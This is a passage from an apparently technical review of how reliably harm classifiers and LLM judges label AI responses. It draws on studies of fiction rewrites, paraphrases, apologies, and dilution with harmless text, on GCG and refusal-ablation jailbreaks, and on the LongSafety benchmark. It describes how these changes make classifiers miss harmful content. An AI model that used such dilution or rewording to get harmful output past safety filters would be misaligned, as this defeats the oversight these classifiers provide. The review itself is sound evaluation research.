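With 50 harmful responses, each 0.02 in the missed-harm columns is one response. The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the originals and 18 of the stories, a difference too large to attribute to chance. WildGuard's misses rose from one to six, which is weaker evidence that style matters. Llama Guard 3 missed two originals and one story, and its false alarms rose from six to nine. This is little evidence that style affects it, though a larger sample might reveal a small effect.

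The HarmBench classifier flagged 55 of the 100 original responses and 39 of the 100 stories, although 50 in each set were harmful. An experiment comparing plain requests with requests for fiction could therefore show a 16-point fall in harm that never happened. The size of this error would depend on the true harmful rate. Fiction and role-play are common ways of varying a prompt, so the error could plausibly occur in practice.

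It is less clear which feature of the stories caused the misses. The example that Eiras and colleagues publish turns a plain list of infiltration methods into a florid tale of shadowy figures, which gives the advice less explicitly and in more words. Both differences may have contributed, and Ghorbanpour and Fraser had found that implied abuse was harder to detect than explicit abuse. A story can also make instructions harder to follow, so the HarmBench classifier may not count it as carrying out the request. The human labels are evidence against this last explanation, although such near-perfect agreement is unusual for judgements of harm and suggests that the items were clear-cut.

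Eiras and colleagues also found that adding harmless text to harmful responses could make classifiers miss many more of them, which fits the results on dilution.

Even rewording within one style can change a classifier's label. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) generated several paraphrases of each response and compared their labels with the original's. At least one paraphrase changed Llama Guard 3's label for 83% of the responses with intermediate scores, 50% of those labeled unsafe with high confidence, and 0.25% of those labeled safe with high confidence.

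These percentages aren't comparable with the flip rates in the RAG experiment. Pinneri and Louizos count a response as flipped if at least one paraphrase changes the label, so the figure tends to rise with the number of paraphrases. Several values for unsafe responses are round, such as 50%, 60% and 75%, so there may have been few such responses. A language model with only four billion parameters wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning, so some may have changed it. Still, the imbalance is a concern for measurement, because rewording removed "unsafe" labels far more readily than it created them.

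Pinneri and Louizos also reduced the problem by training classifiers to give similar scores to all paraphrases of a response, without any new human labels. Llama Guard 3's average flip rate fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and its accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled responses rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. The simplest version of the training, which used the average score of the paraphrases as the target, made some classifiers more consistent by making them call nearly everything safe, and their accuracy fell.

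### Choosing the safer of two responses

In some evaluations, a judge reads two responses to the same request and says which is safer, or declares a tie, instead of labelling each response separately. The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons that one target model wins. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as judges on 2,303 pairs of responses covering child sexual abuse material, other sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm.

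Researchers altered responses in ways that should not affect safety. One alteration put an apology before an otherwise unchanged response, and another used a language model to make the response wordier without adding information. The first test compared each response with its own altered version, so the right answer was always a tie. The second altered all the responses from one target model and measured how much that model's win rate against another model changed.

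The table shows six of the judges. In the tie test, a score of 100 means the judge always preferred the altered version, −100 means it always preferred the original, and 0 means it had no overall preference. The last column shows agreement with human annotators on the unaltered pairs.

| | Apology: tie test | Apology: win-rate shift | Wordiness: tie test | Wordiness: win-rate shift | Agreement with people |
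|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 points | −25 | −1 point | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 points | −14 | −1 point | 68% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 66 | 6 points | 8 | 0 | 71% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 points | −5 | 0 | 70% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 points | 8 | −1 point | 62% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 point | 0 | 0 | 62% |

Apologies shifted the win rate by more than two points for nine of the 11 judges, and by as much as 15. Only Command R penalised apologies substantially. In a real comparison, both target models might apologise in some responses, so the distortion would usually be smaller than in a test that alters every response from one side. It could still decide a close comparison between a model that apologises before complying and one that complies directly.

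Wordiness had little effect, contrary to the common belief that language-model judges favour long answers. It changed each judge's win rate by at most two points, and in the tie test most judges with a preference favoured the shorter version. This is consistent with the dilution experiments, because the rewriting lengthened the whole response and left the harmful share roughly unchanged. Command R did the rewriting, which could have biased its own verdicts and those of Command R Plus.

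The order of the two responses mattered more than either alteration. Swapping them shifted win rates by up to 29 points, so Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran the other tests in both orders and averaged the results. GPT-4 Turbo also changed 5.7% of its choices when given the same comparisons again, but these changes mostly cancelled out and moved win rates by less than a point.

None of these figures gives the error rate of a harm classifier, because choosing between two responses is a different task from labelling one. Suppose a judge's internal harm score is 0.95 for a set of instructions and 0.93 for the same instructions after an apology. With a cut-off of 0.5, it labels both unsafe, so the apology doesn't change the measured rate of harm. If the judge has to choose between them, the difference of 0.02 can make it pick the apologetic version every time. GPT-4 Turbo could therefore mislabel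 very few responses despite its score of 97 in the tie test.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of judging the quality of general chatbot answers, choosing directly between two answers and scoring each one separately. When they made the less-favoured answer in each pair more assertive, wordier or more flattering, about 35% of direct choices reversed, but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores did. In another test, both answers followed the user's formatting instructions equally well. Separate scoring gave them the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, while direct comparison produced a tie in only 2% to 7%.

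*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar gap. Two small GPT-4 models gave pairs of answers nearly equal scores, with average differences of 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale. They still picked winners, and the winner often changed when the comparison was repeated. Neither of these experiments concerned harm, but the same explanation applies generally. A small difference can decide a forced choice, but it changes a label based on a cut-off only if the response is already close to that cut-off.

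Presentation can still affect labels. Zhou and colleagues had eight judges label single replies before and after adding fixed text, without changing the replies themselves. Most judges' verdicts barely changed, but a few judges changed theirs far more often than their noise floors could explain, and the kind of text that affected one judge often had little effect on another. How well a classifier handles apologies, or any other single feature, is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles the rest.

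Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined the judges into juries that decide by majority vote, to try to cancel out their biases. The best jury consisted of Command R Plus, which the alterations hardly affected, and Llama 3 (70B) and Claude 3 Sonnet, which agreed well with people and had opposite biases about the order of the responses. This jury was much less sensitive to the alterations than most single judges, and it agreed with human annotators 70% of the time, close to the best single judge's 71%. But apologies and the order of the responses still affected its decisions. They also chose its members using results from the same data on which they then tested it, so it may do less well on new material. Agreement with people alone would have been a bad way to choose the members, since Command R Plus, the least biased judge, tied for the lowest agreement among the 11 judges.

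## A study that replaced classifier labels with manual ones

In March 2026, a team of researchers released a study of how language models handle harmful text that a user supplies as part of a harmless task. For most of the study, the team used the OpenAI Moderation API to identify harmful responses. When the team varied the length, proportion, position and diversity of the harmful text, it judged both the Moderation API and Llama Guard too inaccurate and labelled the responses by hand. The researchers explained that these attributes of the input carry over into the responses and make the classifiers unreliable.

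The study concerns requests such as translating a passage that describes ways to bully people. Translation is an ordinary task, but a faithful translation makes the advice available to new readers. The researchers wanted to know whether a model would notice this and decline, as a conscientious human translator might.

### The main experiment

An uncensored language model wrote the harmful texts. The team had it produce questions in ten categories from OpenAI's moderation scheme, such as hate, self-harm and graphic violence, and kept 50 per category after removing near-duplicates and unrealistic ones. The model then answered each question five times. The team kept the 1,357 texts that the Moderation API classified as harmful. Their average length ranged from about 230 to 390 tokens, depending on the category.

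Nine target models performed nine tasks on every text, giving 12,213 responses per model. Three tasks stay close to the supplied text (translating it into traditional Chinese, polishing it and summarising it). Three add material, for example by turning the text into a story. The other three rely mostly on information from the model's training, such as writing posts on the same topic about an invented ethnic group. The Moderation API labelled every response, using OpenAI's own cut-offs.

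According to the manual labels, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful responses 44.8% of the time and Llama 3 did so 4.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 had a higher rate than the much older GPT-4 Turbo (35.5% against 21.7%). Translation had the highest average rate across the models, at 51.2%, and writing posts on the same topic had the lowest, at 7.1%.

### How well the Moderation API agreed with people

The team had chosen the Moderation API after two doctoral researchers labelled 600 responses by hand. The API's labels agreed with theirs at a rate of about 0.8. The researchers' agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.89.

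Alpha corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the example of Meg and Owen, who judged ten items and agreed on six. Because 14 of their 20 judgements were "no", chance alone would make them disagree on about 44% of the items. They disagreed on 40%, so alpha is 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.442, or only 0.095.

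*K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) cites Krippendorff's guidance that an alpha of 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor. The annotators' alpha of 0.89 is therefore satisfactory. If about half of the 600 responses were harmful, the annotators disagreed on roughly one response in eighteen.

The API's figure is harder to interpret because it could be either the share of matching labels or an alpha. If it is the share of matching labels, the API got about one response in five wrong, and on the same assumption its alpha would be about 0.6, which is poor. If it is an alpha, the API got only about one in ten wrong. The team also repeated a small trial three times and found almost no variation in the API's results, but a classifier can make the same mistakes each time.

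Neither reading shows whether the API was equally accurate on all nine tasks, whose responses differ in length, form and sometimes language. The translations were in Chinese, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that its older moderation model had limited support for languages other than English. It reported that its new model did better in Chinese than the old one had in English, but the researchers don't say which version they used. Translation still had the highest measured rate, so if the API mainly missed harm in Chinese, the true gap between translation and the other tasks would be even larger. The order of the other tasks is less certain because the API's error rate could differ between stories, summaries and explanations.

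### Labelling by hand

The team ran six ablations, experiments that change one factor and hold the others fixed, on six of the nine target models: Gemma, Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Two annotators labelled each response independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

A model might refuse to translate a text, offer a more polite version instead, and then write something still harmful. It might also decline to write a story because of its sexual content but offer to summarise it. A simple evaluator that searches for refusal phrases would count many such replies as harmless.

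The two human annotators sometimes disagreed, because one didn't know an obscure slur or because they judged the severity of the same description differently. In fewer than 1% of cases, the label depended on context missing from the response, and the annotators marked these responses as harmless. The appendix on annotation describes both annotators as fluent in English but doesn't mention Chinese, which they would have needed to read the translations.

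The manual labelling took more than 300 person-hours across the whole study, which still left little time for each response. The ablations on position and diversity alone imply about 14,000 responses, if the team labelled every combination of model, task and setting. If two annotators read each response and did nothing else, 300 hours would allow about 38 seconds per reading. That is enough to see whether a model has translated a passage or refused, but subtler judgements may have been less reliable at this pace. The reported alpha comes from the 600-response check, so it doesn't show how well the annotators agreed on very long or garbled output.

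### Length, proportion, position and diversity

All six ablations used the 94 texts in the hate category. For the four that varied the text's arrangement, the team cut and rewrote each text to about 100 tokens, then confirmed by hand and with the Moderation API that it was still harmful. The team tested translation and topic writing, and the results below are for translation, where the effects were mostly larger. Some published rates, such as 0.800, are possible with 90 texts but not with 94, so the team probably left out four texts here, as it did in the diversity ablation.

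To vary length without changing the meaning, the team repeated one text, so an 800-token input contained eight copies. They limited inputs to half of each model's context window to leave room for the translation. The limit was 2,048 tokens for Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 4,096 for Gemma and Llama 3. For four of the models, the harmful rate fell slightly as the input grew. When the input came close to the limit, the rate rose by up to 7.8 points for Llama 2 and 21.1 points for Llama 3. The researchers conclude that length by itself matters little for most models.

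The proportion ablation kept the length at ten pieces, or about 1,000 tokens. One to ten of the pieces were copies of the same harmful text, always placed first, and the rest were harmless pieces from news sites. As the harmful share rose from 10% to 100%, the harmful rate fell by 48.9 points for Gemma, 34.4 for Llama 2, 28.9 for Llama 3 and 32.2 for GPT-4 Turbo, though not steadily. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate hardly changed, because the model rarely refused to translate anything. Vicuna's rate rose with the harmful share.

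Harmless text therefore seems to make most of these models less likely to detect the harm. However, an input with a larger harmful share also contains more repetition, and a model might refuse ten identical paragraphs for reasons unrelated to hate. But repetition alone barely lowered the harmful rates of Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo in the length ablation, so it is unlikely to explain drops of 49 and 32 points.

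A classifier would be most likely to distort the results of this ablation, because the target models produced harmful output more often when the harmful share was small, which is also when classifiers miss the most. In *LongGuard*, Llama Guard 3 caught 66% of harmful passages in 256-word texts and 38% in 1,024-word texts, where a 100-word passage makes up about 39% and 10% of the total. If GPT-4 Turbo's true rates of harmful output were 40% at the full share and 72% at a tenth, a classifier with those recall figures and no false alarms would flag 26% of the responses in the first condition and 27% in the second. A real difference of 32 points would shrink to about one point. This only illustrates the possible size of the error, because the recall figures come from different texts, mostly in English, and the first one is for a share well below 100%.

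In the position ablation, the team placed one harmful piece among four harmless ones, about 500 tokens in total, and moved it from first place to last. Llama 3's harmful rate peaked at 80.0% when the harmful piece was third, and Llama 2's peaked at 51.1% when it was fourth. Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo had their lowest rates when it was last. For Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was lower in the middle than at the beginning. Classifier error could also hide a real effect of position, since the classifiers in *LongGuard* missed more harm in the middle of long texts. But the inputs here were far shorter than the ones where that gap became large.

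In the diversity ablation, the team used 90 of the texts and kept the other four as extra material. One version of the input contained two to five copies of one harmful text. The other began with the same text and added different harmful ones. Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo gave fewer harmful responses when the texts differed, with a drop of 30 points for GPT-4 Turbo at five texts. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed no clear change on translation, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did show one on topic writing.

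The researchers think this happens because diversity makes harm easier for a model to detect. But the design can't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of the four specific extra texts. Every five-piece input in the varied condition contained all four, so one especially blatant text could have triggered refusals throughout. Drawing different extra texts for each input would have avoided this.

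### Source of the harm and safety checks

The other two ablations used the original texts at full length. One told models to write posts about a fictional character, using either only the supplied text or their own knowledge as well. Limiting models to the supplied text raised the rate of harmful responses by 8.5 points for Gemma, 12.8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 23.4 for Vicuna and 31.9 for GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 2 and Llama 3 produced none under either instruction. The researchers suggest that models filter their own knowledge more strictly than text from a user. A simpler possibility is that models using their own knowledge dilute the hateful material or replace it with something milder.

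The other ablation compared three translation requests: a plain one, one that told the model to skip any safety check, and one that told it to check the text for violations first. Telling the models to skip the check made little difference except for GPT-4 Turbo, whose harmful rate rose by 23.4 points. Asking for a check brought the rate below 5% for five of the models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate dropped by 72.3 points to 27.7%, so without the check it had translated essentially every text. On more than 93.5% of the texts, the models refused when they had judged the text harmful and complied when they hadn't.

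Manual labels are useful here because a model that performs a safety check may discuss the harmful text before it refuses. The Moderation API can flag such a refusal by mistake, which would make the check look less effective than it was.

### Harmless responses that were not refusals

The annotators read the responses and found that several of the decreases in harm were unrelated to caution. In the length ablation, the small decreases came from models that were confused by the repetition and, for instance, asked the user to stop supplying the same text. Vicuna's harmful rate fell when harmful text made up a small share of the input, mainly because its output was unstable. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo looked safer when the harmful text was in the middle because they skipped it while translating the rest.

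The team also ran the models with public weights past their maximum context length. None produced meaningful output, and most of the text was garbled.

A perfect harm classifier would correctly label all these responses harmless, but a researcher would be wrong to read a lower harmful rate as a sign that the model had become better at recognising harm. The rate fell because GPT-3.5 Turbo translated the document badly when the hateful passage was in the middle of the input, and a user could probably have obtained the missing passage by asking again.

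The researchers think that position has two opposing effects. Placing harmful text in the middle makes a model less likely to refuse it but also more likely to overlook it. In a model that often refuses, such as Llama 3, the first effect is larger and harm goes up. In a model that seldom refuses, refusals can't fall much further, so only the second effect appears and harm goes down. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers don't report the counts of refusals and omissions that would test it directly.

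A scoring scheme can separate failure from refusal more formally than informal reading does. *Think Before You Code* (2026), a study of harmful text in otherwise harmless programming tasks, scores each response by whether the model's code reproduces the harmful text and whether the model warns the user. Reproducing the text without a warning scores 2, reproducing it with a warning scores 1, and leaving it out with a warning scores 0. If the model neither reproduces the text nor warns the user, the study scores the response −1, on the grounds that the model has usually just failed at the task, and excludes it from the average.

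Excluding failures prevents a model from being scored as safe just because it is incompetent, but it can make the averages for short and long inputs hard to compare. If a model fails on 5% of short inputs and 40% of long ones, the two averages cover different sets of tasks. Reporting the failure rate for each condition next to its average would show this difference.

### The missing comparison

The manual labels make the ablations more credible evidence about target models. They are much weaker evidence about classifiers, because the team says the automatic labels became unreliable but gives no table showing how often they disagreed with the manual ones in each condition. Readers can't tell whether the Moderation API failed on long responses, on mixed ones or on all of them, whether it missed harm or raised false alarms, or whether Llama Guard did any worse. The team had manual labels for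 thousands of responses and could have run both tools on them with little extra work.

A rough comparison of published figures suggests that the Moderation API probably missed some of GPT-3.5 Turbo's Chinese translations of hate texts. According to the manual labels, the model translated essentially all 94 original hate texts. In the main experiment, the API flagged an average of 1.32 of the model's nine responses to each hate text. If it had flagged every translation, the other eight tasks together would have accounted for only 0.32 flagged responses per text, compared with about 3.2 across all ten categories. Hate may also have been unusually easy for the model to soften in those other tasks.

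GPT-4 Turbo's results also suggest that the API may have missed harmful responses. In the main experiment, the API flagged none of the model's 1,357 responses to the topic-writing task. In the ablation on the source of harm, which used a similar task, annotators found at least 30 harmful responses to the 94 hate texts when the model had to rely on the supplied text. However, the ablation's instructions were stricter, which could account for much of the gap.

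Neither comparison changes length, proportion, position or diversity. At most, they suggest that the API was already missing harm before the team varied any of these. That would be a reason to distrust the API, but not evidence that its errors differed between the ablations.

The study is also limited in what it can show about the API because the team used the API to select the harmful texts, so the collection contains none that it missed. The API probably detects a faithful translation or summary of a text it readily flags more easily than it detects harmful responses in general, so its labels might have matched people's less often on texts selected by somebody else. The same limit applies to the team's test of whether artificial texts were a fair substitute for real ones. The team rewrote 200 posts from the message board 4chan and found nearly equal harmful rates for the originals and the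 rewrites, but it used the API to select the posts, to identify the 184 rewrites that were still harmful, and to label the responses.

Hate is also only one of the ten harm categories in the main experiment. A few hateful sentences can be recognisable out of context, while instructions for a crime may look harmless until a reader puts the steps together. The target models had their lowest average harmful rate on hate, so the rate had unusually large room to rise. The ablations also left out Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3, the newest models in the study.

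### Classifiers as filters

In a separate experiment, the team tested classifiers directly by having them screen the input before it reached the target model. The team ran the first three versions of Llama Guard and the Moderation API on the 94 hate texts, each with a request for a translation. In one condition, the input contained only the hate text and the request. In another, the same three harmless news articles, each 250 to 350 words long, surrounded every hate text, which made up roughly a fifth of the input. The team also tried Google's Perspective API but left it out because it performed extremely badly.

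The annotators labelled the target model's output whenever the filter let the input through. A text therefore counts towards the reported rate only if the filter misses it *and* the target model produces a harmful response. With the news articles, the rate behind Llama Guard 2 was 9.6% for Gemma and 97.9% for Qwen3. The filter received the same inputs in both cases, but Gemma did not translate most of the texts that got through.

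For each filter, the highest rate among the nine target models is therefore a lower bound on the share of texts the filter missed. The table gives these bounds.

| Filter | Hate text alone | Among news articles | Among news articles, screened in chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 0.053 (5 of 94) | 0.936 (88) | 0.340 (32) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0 | 0.979 (92) | 0.170 (16) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0.787 (74) | 0.032 (3) |
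| Moderation API | 0 | 0.053 (5) | 0.011 (1) |

The bounds are probably close to the true figures. Of the 94 texts surrounded by news, 92 passed Llama Guard 2 and received harmful translations from Qwen3. If Qwen3 responded the same way behind the other filters, at most two of any filter's misses went uncounted. In that case, Llama Guard 3 missed 74 to 76 of the texts, and the Moderation API missed five to seven.

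According to the paper's introduction, surrounding the harmful text with harmless text reduced detection by at least 0.25 for all four filters. The drop was well over 0.25 for the three Llama Guards, but for the Moderation API the table implies a drop of at most seven texts in 94, or about 0.07. Unless the introduction refers to some other measurement, it is wrong about the API, which the team describes as much more resilient when discussing the table.

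Llama Guard 3 caught only about a fifth of the hate texts placed among news articles. This is closer to its poor recall at a similar length in *LongGuard* than to its steadier results with retrieved documents in the study by She and colleagues. Their template separated the harmful request from the documents, whereas here the request was harmless and the hate text was one of four passages to translate. That is more like a classifier looking for one harmful paragraph in a target model's long response.

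The Moderation API's result is encouraging, and it is some of the only controlled evidence on how dilution affects OpenAI's service. It isn't conclusive, because the inputs were only a little over 1,000 words long and the API had already flagged every text when given it alone. If most of those texts scored far above the cut-off, dilution could have lowered their scores considerably without changing many labels.

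This result also gives some reason to question the team's decision to abandon the API in the ablations. A classifier that finds at least 87 of 94 hate texts among news articles should detect one hateful paragraph in a 500-token response reasonably well. But the filter read the original texts, while in the translation ablations the API would have had to judge Chinese. The responses also included confused replies, partial translations and refusals that quoted the user, all of which could have caused false alarms. The team may have been right to distrust the API there, but language or garbled output could explain any unreliability as easily as length or the proportion of hateful text.

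In the last condition, the filters screened the input in chunks of at most 300 words, and every filter missed far fewer texts. Llama Guard 3 went from at least 74 misses to about three, and the Moderation API went from about five to one. The first Llama Guard improved less and still missed about 32 texts, compared with about five when it read the hate text alone. A chunk boundary can cut a hate text in two or leave it next to part of a news article, and the first Llama Guard may be more sensitive to this than the later versions.

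All 94 inputs in each condition contained hate, so the experiment gives no false-positive rates. A filter that flagged everything would have had a perfect score. Splitting a document into chunks increases the risk of wrongly blocking it, because the filter then labels a 1,200-word document at least four times, and one false positive is enough to block it.

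## How the choice of evaluator changes safety benchmark results

Few safety researchers label the same responses both by hand and with several evaluators, so readers rarely know how much a reported attack success rate depends on the evaluator. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *What Counts as Attack Success?* after reviewing 76 red-teaming papers, mostly from large computer science conferences.

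Of the 76 papers, 66 report an attack success rate. Harm classifiers are used in 39 papers, most often Llama Guard, which is used in ten. Language-model judges are used in 35, lists of refusal phrases in 14 and human annotation in 13, and papers often combine these methods. Only five papers develop their own definition of harm, and 23 give none. Most of the others take a definition from earlier work or rely on whatever definition the evaluator uses. The search ended in June 2025 and covered only papers described as red-teaming, so practice may differ in company reports and newer work.

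### Eight evaluators on the same responses

Wan and colleagues tested two attacks on Llama 2 (7B) and Llama 3 (8B), using 520 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection. One attack, GCG, uses automated search to find text that, when added to a request, makes the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The other removes the pattern in the model's activations that governs refusal. Together, the attacks produced 2,080 responses. The first author labelled the 1,040 GCG responses without seeing the evaluators' verdicts and judged 48 harmful.

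| Evaluator | Harmful responses missed (of 48) | Harmless responses flagged (of 992) | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, safe or unsafe, no criteria | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
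| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

The Moderation API made 80 mistakes in 1,040 labels, so its accuracy was 92.3%. That sounds good, but a classifier that called every response safe would have scored 95.4%. Cohen's kappa exposes the problem by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The API flagged 58 responses (5.6%) and the annotator flagged 48 (4.6%). If the API had picked its 58 at random, both would have labeled about 0.3% of the responses unsafe and about 90.1% safe, so they would have agreed 90.3% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.923 − 0.903) ÷ (1 − 0.903), or about 0.21. The classifier that labels everything safe gets a kappa of 0. Krippendorff's alpha is similar, but it calculates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled labels, while kappa uses each rater's own rate.

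The eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, passing 918 and flagging ten, and disagreed on the other 112. Nearly all of the API's mistakes must be among those 112, and the published counts imply that it labelled only about a third of them correctly. Llama Guard 3 labelled at least 80% of them correctly.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests evaluators on a set of responses that excludes most of the easy cases. The team ran five attacks on four target models and had people label 6,642 responses that another automatic judge had already flagged. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, were on average only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Their accuracy on all the responses to an attack would be different, because the test set left out most plain refusals. The labels also can't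 be used to estimate how much harm the first judge missed, because people saw only the responses it flagged. But accuracy varied with the attack, the target model and the type of harm, which are what benchmarks compare.

### Two target models in opposite orders

According to the manual labels in Wan and colleagues' experiment, the GCG attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two models' rates were also within one percentage point of each other under six of the eight evaluators. Under the HarmBench classifier, however, the attack's success rate was more than twice as high for Llama 2 (4.4%) as for Llama 3 (1.9%). The Moderation API's labels gave the opposite order, with 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. After correction for multiple tests, only the API's difference was statistically significant.

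The published totals are detailed enough to work out where each false difference came from.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses (manual labels) | 22 | 26 |
| HarmBench classifier: harmful responses caught | 17 | 10 |
| HarmBench classifier: harmless responses flagged | 6 | 0 |
| Moderation API: harmful responses caught | 7 | 6 |
| Moderation API: harmless responses flagged | 11 | 34 |

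The HarmBench classifier's unsafe recall was 77% on Llama 2 and 38% on Llama 3. Of the 16 harmful Llama 3 responses it missed, 14 answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. The API's recall was poor on both models, but its false-positive rate was three times as high on Llama 3. Most of those false positives were refusals of requests for bombs or other weapons. Both evaluators therefore show differential error, the HarmBench classifier in its recall and the API in its false-positive rate.

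The wording of Llama 3's refusals may explain the false alarms. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that about half of the model's responses to harmful requests began "I cannot provide information". Such a sentence will often go on to name the dangerous subject. The API scores the response without the request, so naming the subject may be part of the reason Llama 3 looked more harmful.

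### Errors and differing definitions of harm

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. The Moderation API has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to misinformation requests. A researcher who doesn't count misinformation as harm wouldn't count these as errors. But the API also missed 12 of the other 25 harmful responses, and the refusals flagged as harmful were mislabeled under any sensible definition.

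Other cases are less clear. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and the API flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the GPT-4o judge with yes-or-no criteria treated it as parody and did not flag it. The correct label depends on whether the researcher wants to count violent text or text that could deceive somebody.

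Evaluators can use the same definition of harm and still label responses differently. The HarmBench classifier and the GPT-4o judge with yes-or-no criteria both look for an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour, but the classifier missed 21 harmful responses and the judge missed nine. This is probably partly because GPT-4o is the more capable model. The classifier also read only the first 1,500 characters of each response, roughly 250 words.

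The cut-off score for counting a response as harmful is a third source of disagreement. Wan and colleagues applied two cut-offs to the same set of GPT-4o scores, which used a 1–5 scale. The attack success rate was 4.6% with a cut-off of 3, and 1.3% when only a score of 5 counted, as in some of the papers they reviewed.

One person assigned the manual labels and wrote the criterion for them after a trial run. For severe requests such as weapons or hacking, a response counted as harmful if it offered steps towards the goal, even steps that would not work. For milder ones such as fake news, the response had to be capable of causing harm. Wan and colleagues treat these labels as one reference point, not as the truth, and another annotator might have decided many of the 112 disputed cases differently. The team also left the list of hazard categories out of Llama Guard 3's instructions, so its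 three misses and 20 false alarms may not represent how it performs when used as Meta intends.

### Why the Moderation API looked better in another study

Chu, Qu and colleagues' translation study, *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), replaced some of its classifier labels with manual ones. On the 600 hand-labelled responses, Llama Guard 2 and 3 were about 80% accurate, and the Moderation API did about as well. That is lower than the 92% in Wan and colleagues' experiment, but the API was probably more useful in the translation study.

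One reason is that harm was more common in Chu and colleagues' main experiment, where the measured harmful rate ranged from 7% to 51% depending on the task, against 4.6% in the GCG responses. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% in both settings. If 30% of responses are harmful, its accuracy is 90.5% and its kappa is 0.77. If 4.6% are harmful, its accuracy rises to 94.3%, but its kappa falls to 0.54 and most of the responses it flags are harmless.

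The types of harm explain why the API caught only 13 of 48 harmful responses better than the rarity of harmful responses does, because recall is calculated from the harmful responses alone. Chu and colleagues took their ten categories from OpenAI's own moderation scheme, so the API had a category for everything they tested. AdvBench contains many requests for misinformation, which the API doesn't cover, and for criminal instructions, which need not contain any alarming words. Wan and colleagues also tried a classifier trained to detect toxic language, and it flagged three of the 1,040 responses, none of them harmful.

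The choice of test items also favoured the API, because Chu and colleagues had used the API to select their harmful texts. Two annotators checked 400 of the selected texts and agreed that all were harmful. This is good evidence that the API rarely raised false alarms on such texts, but it doesn't show how many of the 1,143 candidates the API rejected were also harmful.

### LongSafety's different rules for short and long inputs

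An evaluator can also change within a single benchmark. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 target models on 1,543 risky instructions, both alone and with documents on a related subject that averaged 5,424 words. The average safe rate, the share of cases the benchmark counts as safe, was about 70% for the instructions alone and 35% with the documents.

Their evaluator consists of three copies of GPT-4o mini. The first lists what a safe or unsafe answer to the instruction might look like, the second summarises the documents, and the third uses both results, along with the instruction and the response, to give a verdict. For short inputs, the team removed the summariser and deleted the rules about context from the third copy's instructions. This makes sense, since there is nothing to summarise, but it means that the short and long rates came from different versions of the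 evaluator.

Lu and colleagues checked the full evaluator against manual labels for 500 long cases, half of them unsafe. It labelled 92.0% correctly, compared with 83.8% for Llama Guard 3 and 89.6% for the evaluator without its summariser. The published scores imply that removing the summariser left unsafe recall at about 94% or 95% but raised the false-positive rate from about 11% to 14%. If the same shift applied to short inputs, it would lower the short safe rates by only two or three points and make the true drop slightly larger than reported. But the team didn't test either version on short inputs, so both versions' error rates there are unknown.

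A difference in the scoring rule probably matters more. For long inputs, the team ran each case twice, once with the instruction before the documents and once with it after, and counted the case as safe only if both responses were safe. Short inputs needed one safe response. If each response is safe with probability s and the two are independent, both are safe with probability s². A model that is safe 70% of the time would then score 49% on long inputs without behaving worse. The last column of the table applies this calculation to the safe-response rates for short inputs.

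| | Safe rate, instruction alone | Safe rate, with documents | Expected from the two-response rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 44.7% | 20.1% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

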